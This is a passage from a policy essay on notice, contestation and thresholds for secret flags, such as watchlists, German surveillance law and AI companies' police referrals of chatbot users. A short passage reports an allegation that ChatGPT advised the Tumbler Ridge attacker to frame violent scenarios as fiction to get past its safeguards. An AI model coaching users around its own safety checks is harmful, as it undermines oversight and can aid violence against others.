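Most of those legal rights begin only once a flag has consequences, and authorities have serious reasons not to give notice earlier. As with bank reports, a warning could let a suspect destroy evidence or avoid the next flag. It could also lead an attacker to act sooner, and a patient criminal could open several accounts to find out what gets reported.

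Secrecy also has to cover people who are not under suspicion. If an agency cleared those people whenever they asked, anyone it refused to clear would know they were under suspicion. The American government therefore generally refuses to confirm or deny that a person is on its terrorist watchlist. According to GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the FBI instructs local police who stop a listed driver not to mention the list.

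The strength of these reasons depends on what the suspect could do with a warning. A chatbot user could get rid of a weapon but couldn't delete the company's copy of the conversation. The risk that users will game the system depends mostly on how much the notice reveals. Telling a user "We have reported you to the police" reveals far less than quoting the sentence that triggered the flag.

### When notice does more good than harm

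Suppose the company in the invented chatbot example tells all 1,072 people it refers to the police, 72 of whom are planning an attack. Let W be the average harm from warning a real planner, and S the average harm that notice saves a wrongly flagged person. Notice does more good than harm if

1,000 × S > 72 × W

which means that W ÷ S has to be below 1,000 ÷ 72, or about 14. Notice therefore pays unless warning a planner does more than 14 times as much harm as it saves a wrongly flagged person. The limit depends on precision. At the low threshold in the earlier table, with 10,000 false referrals and 76 real ones, it rises to about 132. At the high threshold it falls to about 2. The less reliable the flags are, the better the case for telling people about them.

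Immediate notice of a suspected attack could easily fail this test. As before, suppose a false flag does 1 unit of harm at first contact and 1 more for each month until somebody corrects it, and a miss does 10,000. If notice lets wrongly flagged people clear their names in 3 months instead of 60, it spares each of them 57 units. If notice to a real planner halves the benefit of catching them, it does 5,000 units of harm, about 88 times what it spares one wrongly flagged person.

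If the company waits six months, most of the investigations will have ended and a warning will do only 100 units of harm. People who were wrongly flagged will clear their names after nine months, which still spares them 51 units each, so the ratio falls to about 2. The delay gives up a tenth of the benefit but avoids 98% of the harm.

Even delayed notice fails if hardly anyone uses it. Appeals resolved roughly 7% of Michigan's fraud findings. If the same share of wrongly flagged people clear their names, notice saves 3,570 units but costs 7,200. At least 14% would have to succeed for notice to break even. A short form that asks for an explanation would probably get more answers than a page about appeal rights. Notice can also frighten someone whose flag would never have affected them, so it makes more sense for escalations than for alerts that a reviewer closes the same day.

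### Delayed notice in Germany

A German law of 1968, the G 10, lets the intelligence services open letters and tap phones. It originally forbade them to tell the people under surveillance. In 1970 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the authorities must notify them as soon as they can without jeopardising the purpose of the surveillance. Anyone notified can ask a court to review the surveillance, sue for damages or demand that the services destroy the records.

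In *Klass v. Germany*, several lawyers challenged Germany's surveillance law, the G 10, although they couldn't show that anyone had monitored them. The European Court of Human Rights agreed to hear them, which matters for anyone who suspects a secret flag but can't prove it. In 1978, however, it ruled unanimously that the law did not violate their rights. The judges pointed out that a danger may last for decades after the surveillance of one person ends, and that notice could reveal how the services work. Since secrecy prevents people from defending themselves, the court held that other procedures must provide "adequate and equivalent guarantees". *Bulk interception regimes*, a summary of later rulings, lists two rulings that call notice "desirable" once it no longer endangers the purpose of the surveillance.

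During the case, the German government said it notifies people it has monitored by mistake, for instance after confusing two phone numbers. It makes sense to start with this group, because they have the most to gain from notice and usually don't know a suspect they could warn.

The Bundestag's *Bericht über die Durchführung des Gesetzes* (2024) explains that the services now need the agreement of the G 10 Commission, an independent body appointed by a parliamentary committee, to postpone or withhold notice. The BfDI, Germany's federal data protection regulator, describes notice after surveillance ends as the general rule, whichever law authorised the surveillance.

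However, exceptions are common. According to *Raising individuals' awareness*, in 2016 the Commission decided not to inform 1,040 people and institutions yet, and agreed unanimously that 188 would never be informed. The Netherlands also had a duty to notify, but the authorities there told nobody between 2007 and 2010. In 2013, the Dutch oversight body found that thirteen people had since been told.

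An AI company could copy the German default and tell the user six months after a referral, unless the police persuaded an independent body to extend the delay. The American emergency exception does not forbid this. The police would need to tell companies when a case was still active, which would also give companies a little of the feedback they now lack.

### The gist of the accusation

A notice is of little use if it doesn't tell people what they are accused of, as those on the Dutch tax authority's blacklist found when the authority could no longer say why it had listed them. British cases about terrorism suspects have set a fairly clear minimum for what a person must be told. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain detained some foreign suspects without trial, partly on evidence they could not see. In *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights ruled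 that a detainee must know enough about the allegations to answer them effectively. The judges gave the example of an allegation that a man attended a training camp at a stated place between stated dates. He can offer an alibi without learning who reported him, whereas he can do very little about a general claim that he has links to extremists.

Later that year, in *AF (No 3)*, Britain's highest court applied this rule to control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on suspects. The government then revoked AF's order instead of telling him more. A right to the gist can therefore force an authority to choose between disclosing a secret and lifting a restriction, and sometimes a dangerous person will benefit from the choice.

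The conflict should be milder for a chatbot referral, because the user wrote the words and there is usually no informant to protect. A notice such as "We reported a message of 3 March about attacking a school" would let a novelist send in the chapter the message came from, without revealing a score or a list of key phrases. Mark, the father whose medical photos Google reported, would have needed only the date of the upload to find the message from the doctor's office.

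Britain uses special advocates when even the gist has to stay secret, or when the person needs help answering the rest of the evidence. These are lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and argue the person's side in a closed hearing. They can point out that a source is unreliable, or that two reports repeat the same rumour. But once they have read the evidence, they generally can't discuss the case with the person without the court's permission. An advocate might read that a man met a terrorist in a café on a certain day and have no way to find out that he was in hospital. If the man knows the gist, he can mention the hospital before the advocate sees anything secret.

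Special advocates have been among the system's harshest critics. When the government proposed in 2011 to use closed hearings in more civil cases, most of them replied that such hearings were inherently unfair. They also complained that they had no practical way to call their own evidence. A hearing with a special advocate is better than one where nobody opposes the government, but it is too slow and expensive for a thousand police referrals. It suits a small number of cases where the state wants to do something lasting, such as refusing asylum because of a security alert.

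### The American no-fly list

The no-fly list is the best evidence of what happens when an authority moves from total secrecy to a partial explanation. It is part of the terrorist watchlist, which contains over a million people, about 6,000 of them Americans, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*. Officials can add an American to the main watchlist on "reasonable suspicion" of involvement in terrorism. To ban an American from flying, they must also find that the person poses a threat of terrorist violence.

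People on the no-fly list find out that something is wrong when they try to board a plane, so refusing to confirm that they are listed protects less than secrecy usually does. Yet for years, travellers who complained to the Department of Homeland Security's redress programme, DHS TRIP, got a reply that did not reveal whether they were on the list. Thirteen Americans who couldn't fly sued in *Latif v. Holder*, and in 2014 a federal judge ruled that the programme denied them due process. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Mislabeled as a Threat* notes that the department changed its practice after the ruling and now tells Americans if they are on the no-fly list. A federal appeals court upheld the revised process in 2019.

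The process now has three stages. A traveller first files an ordinary complaint, and officials review any watchlist record. An American who was kept off a flight because of the list can then ask for confirmation that they are on it and, "where possible", the reasons, and can send evidence in reply. Finally, the head of the Transportation Security Administration can keep the person on the list, remove them, move them to a less restrictive list or send the case back for reconsideration.

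GAO analysed about 20,000 complaints that citizens and permanent residents made between December 2021 and September 2023. Only 289 involved the watchlist. In 21 of these, screeners had confused the traveller with somebody on the list. The other 268 people were on it, and the table shows what happened to them.

| Outcome for people on the watchlist who complained | Number | Share of the 268 |
|---|---|---|
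| No change | 171 | 64% |
| Removed | 88 | 33% |
| Moved to a less restrictive list | 9 | 3% |

A removal means that officials no longer thought the listing was justified. It doesn't prove that the original listing was a mistake, because the person may since have cut ties with a suspect. Only about 4% of the 6,000 listed Americans complained. If even a tenth of the others would be removed after the same review, more than 500 Americans on the watchlist shouldn't be there.

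The explanations seem to have led to far fewer changes than the reviews. Over the same period, nine people used the second stage to ask why they were on the no-fly list. By the end of the period, the government had moved one of them to a less restrictive list and was still handling the other eight cases. One person went on to the final stage and stayed on the no-fly list. These numbers are too small to show whether giving reasons helps, but most of the 88 people who got off the watchlist must have done so without being given any, after their complaints made officials look at their files again.

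Officials could review a flag without waiting for a complaint. The government says it reviews Americans' records every year, but Just Security quotes an oversight board's finding that it "prioritizes acquiring new terrorism information" over checking what it already holds. Lawsuits also prompt a review. When someone who has complained to DHS TRIP about a watchlist matter sues, the agencies involved have ten days to send any update that might affect the person's status.

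The reform left out most of the people affected. Travellers on the Selectee List, which leads to intensive searches, still don't learn their status. The oversight board recommended telling Americans they are on the list if they complain after repeated searches. It also recommended considering whether lawyers with security clearance could see classified evidence. DHS TRIP also handles only travel problems, so it can't help someone who believes the watchlist led a bank to freeze their account.

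### Removal without an explanation

An authority can end a challenge by removing the flag, and the person then never learns whether it was justified. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), Yonas Fikre, an American who had emigrated from Sudan, flew there on business in 2009. He alleged that two FBI agents at the US embassy told him he was on the no-fly list and offered to help get him off it if he became an informant. He sued. The government took him off the list in 2016 and argued there was nothing left to decide.

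The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The government had promised not to put Fikre back on the list based on "currently available information", but this did not rule out listing him again for similar conduct, so he could continue his case (Howe, 2024, *Supreme Court rules No Fly List dispute can go forward*). The Hill's *Supreme Court unanimously rules against government in No Fly List case* reports that the government also warned that such lawsuits could force it to reveal classified information, but the Court did not accept this as a reason to end the case at the outset. A year later, an appeals court cited the ruling when it revived a former airman's claim, according to Law360's *Federal Bureau of Investigation, et al., Petitioners v. Yonas Fikre*.

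The ruling gives agencies a reason to record why they remove a flag, since a court may ask. But Fikre won only the right to continue his lawsuit, eight years after he came off the list. He was able to sue because someone had told him he was on it.

### Checks that don't need the flagged person

Someone else can examine a secret flag on the person's behalf. The Belgian police data regulator did this for the man with ten demonstrations on his record, although it couldn't tell him what it found. The United States has a comparable scheme for foreigners, mainly Europeans, who believe American intelligence agencies have misused their data. An official investigates, a special court can review the result, and the complainant does not learn whether any surveillance took place. DataGuidance reports that the scheme had received no qualifying complaints by 5 November 2024. A regulator should therefore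 select files for review, including some at random, rather than wait for complaints.

Regulators also need access and independence. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose watchlist report Just Security discusses, can read classified material. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) says the board played a major role in exposing violations under Section 702, an American foreign surveillance law. But President Trump dismissed the board's Democratic members in January 2025, days after the watchlist report came out, and by April 2026 it had one member left. If the government can dismiss an inspector at will, people who can't appeal lose their only protection.

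Unlike a later inspection, independent approval can stop a mistake before it does any harm. Except in urgent cases, Germany's G 10 Commission must approve each surveillance measure before it starts. Its members meet monthly, read the original files and can enter the intelligence services' offices at any time. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *BVerwG 6 A 9.14, Judgment of 14 Dezember 2016* (2016), a ruling by the country's highest administrative court, discusses the need for "procedural compensation" when people can't fully protect their own rights in court.

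The Commission can work this carefully because there are few cases. The three federal services carried out 129 measures against individuals in the first half of 2022 and 122 in the second, and some measures may be counted in both halves. A similar body could handle OpenAI's referrals, which number about 200 a quarter, but a monthly meeting would come too late when somebody says they will attack tomorrow. For most other surveillance, German law lets a prosecutor or ministry act alone in an emergency, but a court must confirm the order within three working days. An AI company could likewise report an urgent threat at once and have an outsider check the decision within three days. The company would have to tell the police if the outsider disagreed.

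Another possibility is to give a member of staff the job of arguing against each referral. Nobody seems to have published a trial of this for police referrals, though American judges who authorise secret surveillance can appoint an outside lawyer to argue for privacy. The terrorist watchlist has a weaker version, since its records can include "substantive mitigating information", which presumably suggests that the person is not a threat.

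An opponent who only makes reviewers more hesitant has the same effect as a higher threshold. To do better, the opponent has to find new evidence, such as an earlier conversation in which the user outlined the novel. Suppose an opponent in the invented example persuades the company to drop 300 of the 1,000 false referrals and 5 of the 72 real ones. That spares 60 innocent people for each planner missed, compared with about 38 for raising the threshold from the middle setting to the high one. At two hours a case, the work would take little more than one full-time employee. The company should also let the colleague who wants to call the police argue back, because at Tumbler Ridge the employees who recommended a referral were right about the danger.

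### How long a flag lasts and how far it travels

Automatic expiry limits the harm from a mistaken flag even if nobody discovers the mistake, and it works without alerting the person flagged. A German surveillance order lasts at most three months, and the services have to apply again to extend it. With the invented figures above, deleting an unconfirmed flag after 12 months limits the harm of a false positive to 13 units, compared with 61 if the flag lasts 60 months.

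Flags on real threats would expire too. The Tumbler Ridge attack came about eight months after OpenAI closed the account, so a six-month limit would have removed a referral before the police needed it. When a flag reaches its expiry date, authorities should therefore decide again whether to keep it if there is new evidence, and delete it if there is none. Deleting every record of a flag can also hurt innocent people, who may later need the record to prove what happened. Authorities could keep a sealed copy for courts and auditors that doesn't appear in officers' searches.

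Corrections are simple when screeners have confused one person with another. Just Security reports that 40% of the people screeners initially flag as possible watchlist matches turn out not to match. Travellers whom DHS TRIP finds to have been misidentified go on a "Cleared List", which GAO says is nearly 100% effective at preventing airport screening from treating them as high-risk. Border officials can enter a similar override for travellers they have misidentified.

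A false claim about the right person is much harder to correct after other agencies have copied it. Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian student at Stanford, ended up on the no-fly list because an FBI agent filled in a form the wrong way round in 2004. He realised this only in 2013, when her lawyers questioned him. A judge then ordered the government to trace the mistake through its records and correct it. If an AI company reports a user to the FBI, the FBI may alert a foreign police force. The company should therefore keep a list of known recipients and ask each of them to send any correction to everyone they passed the report to. Some copies will still go uncorrected, particularly abroad.

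### Compensation and published errors

People can be compensated for a mistake only if they are eventually told about it. Having to pay compensation can also give the organisation a reason to be careful. If a company had to pay $5,000 for each referral that the police found to be unfounded, the 1,000 false referrals in the invented example would cost it $5 million. The company could keep its safe harbour against lawsuits, because the payment would not require proof that it had acted badly. However, it might then lobby against any finding that a referral was unfounded. The police or a separate body would have to make those findings.

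Published error rates help even when individuals can't come forward, because courts, journalists and legislators can use them to challenge the system as a whole. The watchlist outcomes above are useful for this reason. They exist because outside bodies had access to the data, although the agencies stopped the oversight board from publishing some information it had previously been free to publish. For secret flags, an error rate has to come from an audit with confirmed outcomes rather than a count of complaints.

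### Matching the design to the field

Research on contestable AI mostly assumes that people know a decision has been made about them. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, warned that automated systems were deciding on benefits and travel without proper notice or hearings, and proposed audit trails that record the facts and rules behind each decision. An audit trail is even more useful for a secret flag, because the person may not learn of the flag until years later, when nobody remembers the case.

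*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) classifies laws by whether they spell out a procedure for challenging a decision or leave it vague, and by whether they also give people substantive rights. DHS TRIP has a fairly detailed procedure, but it is of limited use if the standard for listing someone is so loose that almost any listing meets it. Just Security argues that the watchlist's standard is this loose.

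*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) combines explanations and human review on request with built-in safeguards and tools that let third parties examine a system. Someone who doesn't know about a flag can't request a review, so the safeguards and third parties matter more until the person can be told. The table applies this to the four fields. In each, notice should include the gist, and corrections should go to everyone who received the flag.

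| Field | When to tell the person | What should protect them until then | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border and asylum | Before a refusal, if the flag counted against them | Scheduled rereading of files, and a special advocate where security evidence must stay secret | Informants, and data already sent abroad |
| Welfare and banking | Before a welfare payment stops; after a bank inquiry closes | Questions to the person before a penalty or report, and expiry of unproven suspicions | Bans on tipping off bank customers |
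| Child-safety reporting | Once police close the case | A trained person's check of every classifier flag, and random inspections by a regulator | The victim may live with the suspect |
| AI companies' police referrals | After about six months, unless an independent body extends the delay | An internal opponent, and outside approval before a referral or within three days of an urgent one | Police rarely report outcomes to the company |

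## Should the threshold be higher when the flagged person cannot answer?

Few organisations have adopted those safeguards, so most still have to choose a threshold for people who can't answer a flag. Scholars of criminal law and surveillance have defended principles that support four different policies: raise the threshold, keep it low, escalate only if the person gets some way to answer, or set a separate threshold for each consequence. Most of these scholars were not writing about AI, so applying their principles to AI flags takes some extrapolation.

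*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), an American case about disability payments, offers a common way to compare the four. The Supreme Court weighed the three factors described earlier (the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of further safeguards, and the public interest) and decided that the government could stop someone's payments before holding a hearing. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)*, claimants could see the evidence and answer it at a later hearing, and those who won received all their missed payments. A person whom a company secretly reports to the police may never get a later hearing, and nobody can undo an armed search.

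The judges in *Mathews* were deciding whether to require a safeguard, whereas a company that sets a threshold decides how strong its evidence must be. The four policies differ partly on whether stronger evidence can make up for a missing safeguard.

### Raise the threshold

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer." The idea is much older. *n Guilty Men* quotes the passage in Genesis where Abraham bargains with God to spare a city for the sake of fewer and fewer good people, ending at ten.

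Nobody intends the ten in Blackstone's ratio to be exact, as Johnson explains in *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice*. The principle is that a legal system should let more guilty people go in order to punish fewer innocent ones, even if it makes more mistakes overall. If companies applied the ratio literally, it would rule out almost every police referral. At the high threshold in the earlier chatbot example, the company misses 52 planners and refers 100 innocent people, but ten misses for each innocent person referred would allow it to refer only five innocent people.

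Secrecy adds to the case for Blackstone's principle. Investigators and the public benefit from secrecy, while an innocent person who can't correct a mistake bears much of the harm. The public could bear more of that harm by accepting a few more missed cases. Johnson defends the principle because it promotes equality, and a higher threshold would leave fewer people with this unequal burden. In the terms of *Mathews*, requiring stronger evidence reduces the risk of a mistake when no further safeguard is available.

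*The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (Epps, 2015) argues that the Blackstone principle could hurt the innocent people it is supposed to protect. If it leads to more crime, legislators may respond with broader laws and longer sentences. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat report* (2026). If a high flagging threshold leads to a notorious miss, legislators might similarly respond by making reporting compulsory, and more innocent users would then face the police.

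Bronsteen and Masur (2015), in *The Overlooked Benefits of the Blackstone Principle*, reply that nobody knows whether such indirect effects are good or bad overall. They also cite research finding that prisoners adapt to much of prison life, so the tenth year is not nearly as bad as the first. One year inside does almost as much damage to their work, health and relationships after release as ten years do. An innocent person therefore gains far more from avoiding prison altogether than from a shorter sentence.

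This research supports caution about flagging anybody, but it weakens the claim that a flag is much worse when nobody corrects it. In the earlier example, every month under suspicion was equally bad. If first contact does 20 units of harm and each month adds 0.5, a mistake that lasts 60 months is about 2.3 times as bad as one that lasts 3 months, not 15 times. A file that repeatedly causes someone to be refused jobs or visas is different, because each refusal does new damage.

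Public opinion doesn't settle the matter either. Epps accepts that Blackstone's principle fits most people's intuitions, but Bastian's *Aversion to Error* reports research in which Americans considered wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions equally serious.

### Keep it low

A high threshold can require evidence that only an investigation would produce. Kaplow describes this problem in civil lawsuits, where plaintiffs may need information that only the defendant has before a court will let them ask for it. A chatbot company can't check whether a user owns a gun, but the police often can. If a police inquiry reliably separates real cases from false ones, it is the further safeguard that judges must consider under *Mathews*.

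*Optimal Multistage Adjudication* (Kaplow, 2017) also counts the burden that the next stage places on the person under investigation, so it doesn't follow that every early threshold should be low.

Victims can't contest a mistake either. People in Tumbler Ridge couldn't object when OpenAI decided not to call the police, because they didn't know anyone had flagged the account. Lior (2026), as summarised by Cheon and colleagues, argues that AI companies could owe potential victims a narrow duty to protect or warn them, modelled on the one therapists have.

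*The chatbot murder guide* (2026), an Al Jazeera report reposted by Grenada Chronicle, quotes the civil liberties lawyer Jenin Younes, who calls forcing companies to build a surveillance system "probably a bridge too far". Her objection has less force against companies that already monitor their users. The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI channel called AutoInvestigator, which alerts staff to worrying activity among the company's 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's referral threshold only determines what happens to conversations its staff have already read.

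The case for a low threshold depends on the police clearing innocent people quickly. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a San Francisco man who had allegedly claimed to own a rifle and suggested he had the company's chief executive "in his sights". He told a newspaper he was joking, and the police neither detained nor charged him, according to Grenada Chronicle. But officials don't always clear people properly, as the Dutch tax authority's FSV blacklist showed.

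### No escalation without a way to answer

Some critics would change the procedure instead of the threshold. Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, argues that wrongdoing by some people does not justify imposing extra burdens on others who resemble them. The state may use a predictor only if people can control it, know that it counts, and get benefits that outweigh any extra burden they can't avoid. Secret criteria fail the second condition even if they are very accurate. On this view, an authority that can't offer a way to answer should not act on the flag.

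In *Beyond “Fairness”*, Sabera builds on Jorgensen's work and argues that making algorithms fairer would not make it right to punish people based on predictions. A referral isn't a punishment, though it can lead to one.

Jorgensen's argument applies most clearly to flags based on other people's behaviour, such as a fraud score that rises because a claimant resembles past offenders. Someone who types a threat may still be innocent, but the company is judging them at least partly on something they did themselves.

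Publishing the criteria could help real suspects avoid detection. Jorgensen answers that this matters only if the criteria are loosely connected to the crime and suspects can easily avoid them without becoming less dangerous. Publicity can even help when the criterion is a preparatory act, such as buying a large quantity of explosive fertiliser, because a plotter who avoids the purchase will find it harder to build a bomb. That reply works less well for chat messages, because a person who has bought a gun can easily stop mentioning it to a chatbot and remain just as dangerous.

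A strict version of this policy would also prevent a company from reporting an attack planned for tomorrow if the user could never answer. *Mathews* suggests a more plausible version, in which the authority acts first and the person answers later. But someone has to guarantee that the person gets that chance to answer. Cheon and colleagues found that none of the six companies they studied promises to tell users about a referral, even after the danger has passed.

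### A threshold for each consequence

The more a response intrudes on someone, the stronger the reason for it should be. *Let's Not Bury TERRY* (Slobogin, 1998) draws this proportionality principle from *Terry v. Ohio*, a 1968 ruling that let American police frisk people on weaker evidence than they need for an arrest.

In *Policing, Databases, and Surveillance*, Slobogin discusses an anonymous caller who accuses a schoolteacher of dealing drugs and gives details of the next deal. The police might be justified in checking whether the teacher calls a certain number around that time, but not in collecting all his phone, bank and travel records. Slobogin admits that it is hard to draw a line between, say, a week's records and a month's. The rule is stricter for organisations that hold people's data in trust, which should volunteer information only when this is necessary to stop a serious wrong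 that is happening or imminent.

Cheon and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI companies. A company would normally go to the police only about an imminent threat to an identifiable target, and never about a risk to property alone. Otherwise it would warn users, restrict their accounts or direct them to counselling. It could also go to the police when the target or date was unclear, but only if the conversation showed concrete preparations and a person had confirmed that the user intended an attack and could realistically carry it out.

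They would also require a court's approval before the state could punish a user for the conversation itself. The Florida woman whom Anthropic reported would have had this protection before facing a felony charge over what she typed to Claude. Court approval would make false referrals less harmful, so it would also support a somewhat lower threshold for referring people.

Graded responses fit *Mathews* well, because the flagged person's interest is greater when the consequence is more severe. But a milder response doesn't always justify a lower threshold. The table applies the cost formula to invented figures. The benefit is the harm that a response prevents if the user is planning an attack.

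| Response | Harm to an innocent user | Benefit if the danger is real | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer of a crisis line | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Ban | 2 | 20 | 9.1% |
| Police referral, corrected after 3 months | 4 | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| Police referral, uncorrected for 60 months | 61 | 1,000 | 5.7% |

Although the ban does less harm than either referral, it needs the strongest evidence here because it prevents so little. A company may still ban someone for breaking its rules, but it shouldn't treat the ban as a safe compromise when it can't decide whether to call the police.

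### Is an investigation itself a harm?

People who favour a low threshold tend to see an investigation as a way to find out what happened, while people who favour a high one see it as something done to the person investigated. Bronsteen and Masur argue that being charged and acquitted is typically much worse than never being charged. They quote Epps's reply that an arrest without a conviction would carry less stigma if the system did not follow Blackstone's principle. Perhaps a police visit over a chat log would also carry less stigma if such visits were common, but officers would still have searched the person's house.

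Investigations can also affect people who are never investigated. Cheon and colleagues cite research showing that people viewed fewer Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive subjects after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American government surveillance. It is uncertain whether chatbot users would react the same way.

### Would a report have prevented the attack?

A missed case is a reason to lower the threshold only if reporting it would have prevented harm. If referrals prevented a tenth as much harm as the table assumes, their benefit would be 100 units, and the thresholds would rise to 3.8% with a correction after three months and 37.9% without one. Two people who agree on Blackstone's ratio could therefore disagree about whether to refer someone because one of them trusts the police more.

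Tumbler Ridge is only weak evidence on this point. In October 2026, American authorities charged a man in Washington State with conspiring with the attacker to plan the shooting, according to Grenada Chronicle. If the allegation is true, an investigation might have found evidence of the plot outside ChatGPT. That makes it somewhat more plausible that a referral could have helped, but whether it would have depends on when the two began planning and how far the police would have looked.

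### Who may impose a risk on whom?

Every threshold puts somebody at risk without their consent. One way to justify this is to show that, before anyone knows who will be flagged, each person can expect to be better off under the policy. Suppose referrals in the chatbot example save 50 lives a year, all of them among the 100 million users. Each user's chance of being saved is one in 2 million, and each innocent user's chance of a false referral is about one in 100,000, or 20 times as high. The policy is then in an ordinary user's interest if death is more than 20 times as bad as a false referral, and most people would probably agree that it is.

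The answer can change for people who write about violence. If thriller writers are 100 times as likely as other users to be wrongly referred, their risk is one in 1,000. The policy is in their interest only if death is more than 2,000 times as bad as a false referral. It is much less obvious that death is that much worse if a false referral can lead to an armed search and years under suspicion.

In *Hassle*, Bambauer (2015) looks at how many innocent people a search method affects as well as how often it finds evidence. In *The Definition of Suspicion in an Era of Modern Policing*, Slobogin (2016) describes an example in which a study suggests that many dorm rooms contain evidence of a crime. Bambauer would let the police search ten at random, because the searches would probably succeed and few innocent students would suffer. Random selection also spreads the risk evenly, unlike a detector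 that keeps reacting to fiction.

Jorgensen would say that an average benefit to all users does not justify the extra burden on the thriller writer unless the writer also benefits enough to outweigh it. Supporters of a low threshold can reply that schoolchildren did not agree to bear a higher risk of attack so that adults could write undisturbed. Either policy imposes a risk on people who did nothing wrong. Each child is much less likely to be harmed than the writer, but the possible harm is far worse.

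### A novelist's violent chat

Suppose a user spends three weeks asking a chatbot for help with a thriller. The narrator, a sacked teacher, has bought a shotgun and wants to attack a school that has the same name as a real one in the user's town. The reviewers can't tell whether the user is a novelist. They estimate that one in 50 users with a history like hers is planning an attack.

Calling a violent conversation fiction doesn't settle whether it is dangerous. A magazine report alleges that ChatGPT advised the Tumbler Ridge attacker to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). The magazine did not describe its sources. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told Al Jazeera in a report that Grenada Chronicle reposted that current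 models can't reliably separate hypothetical conversations from dangerous ones, and that a low threshold could wrongly flag a creative writer.

Suppose she also types, outside the story, that she has bought a shotgun and will use it at the school on Thursday. The reviewers raise their estimate to 20%. The table uses the referral thresholds above and assumes nobody will tell her about a referral.

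| Policy | Story only, 2% | After the message about Thursday, 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold | No referral, because 2% is below 5.7% | Referral |
| Keep it low | Referral, because the police should clear her quickly | Referral |
| No escalation without a way to answer | No referral | No referral, unless someone guarantees a later challenge |
| Match the threshold to the consequence | A question, a warning or an offer of help | Referral |

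When the reviewers have only the story, the disagreement is mostly about what the police would do with a referral. If they would check her publishing history, close the file within three months and delete it, the harm to her would be about 4 units even if she never heard about it. The threshold would then be 0.4%, and someone who had wanted a higher one could agree to the referral. If the police would leave the file open for years, someone who had wanted a low threshold would have good reason to reconsider. Referring all 50 users with such a history would expose 49 innocent people to an inquiry, while referring none would leave one planner unreported.

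Asking her about the story is less intrusive than a referral, but it might not help much, because someone planning an attack could have the chatbot write a convincing chapter in seconds. An old draft or a letter from a publisher would be better evidence, although an unpublished beginner may have neither. Asking could also warn a planner, so it makes more sense when nothing suggests an attack is close.

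Three of the policies apply to the message about Thursday, which names a target and a date, and the gun no longer belongs only to a character. Refusing to call the police because she has no right to respond later would protect her at the expense of children who can't protect themselves. It is much easier to defend a rule that lets the company call at once and requires an independent review of the referral afterwards. If the message turns out to be a line of dialogue that she pasted into the wrong place, she will still need a way to get the police file corrected.
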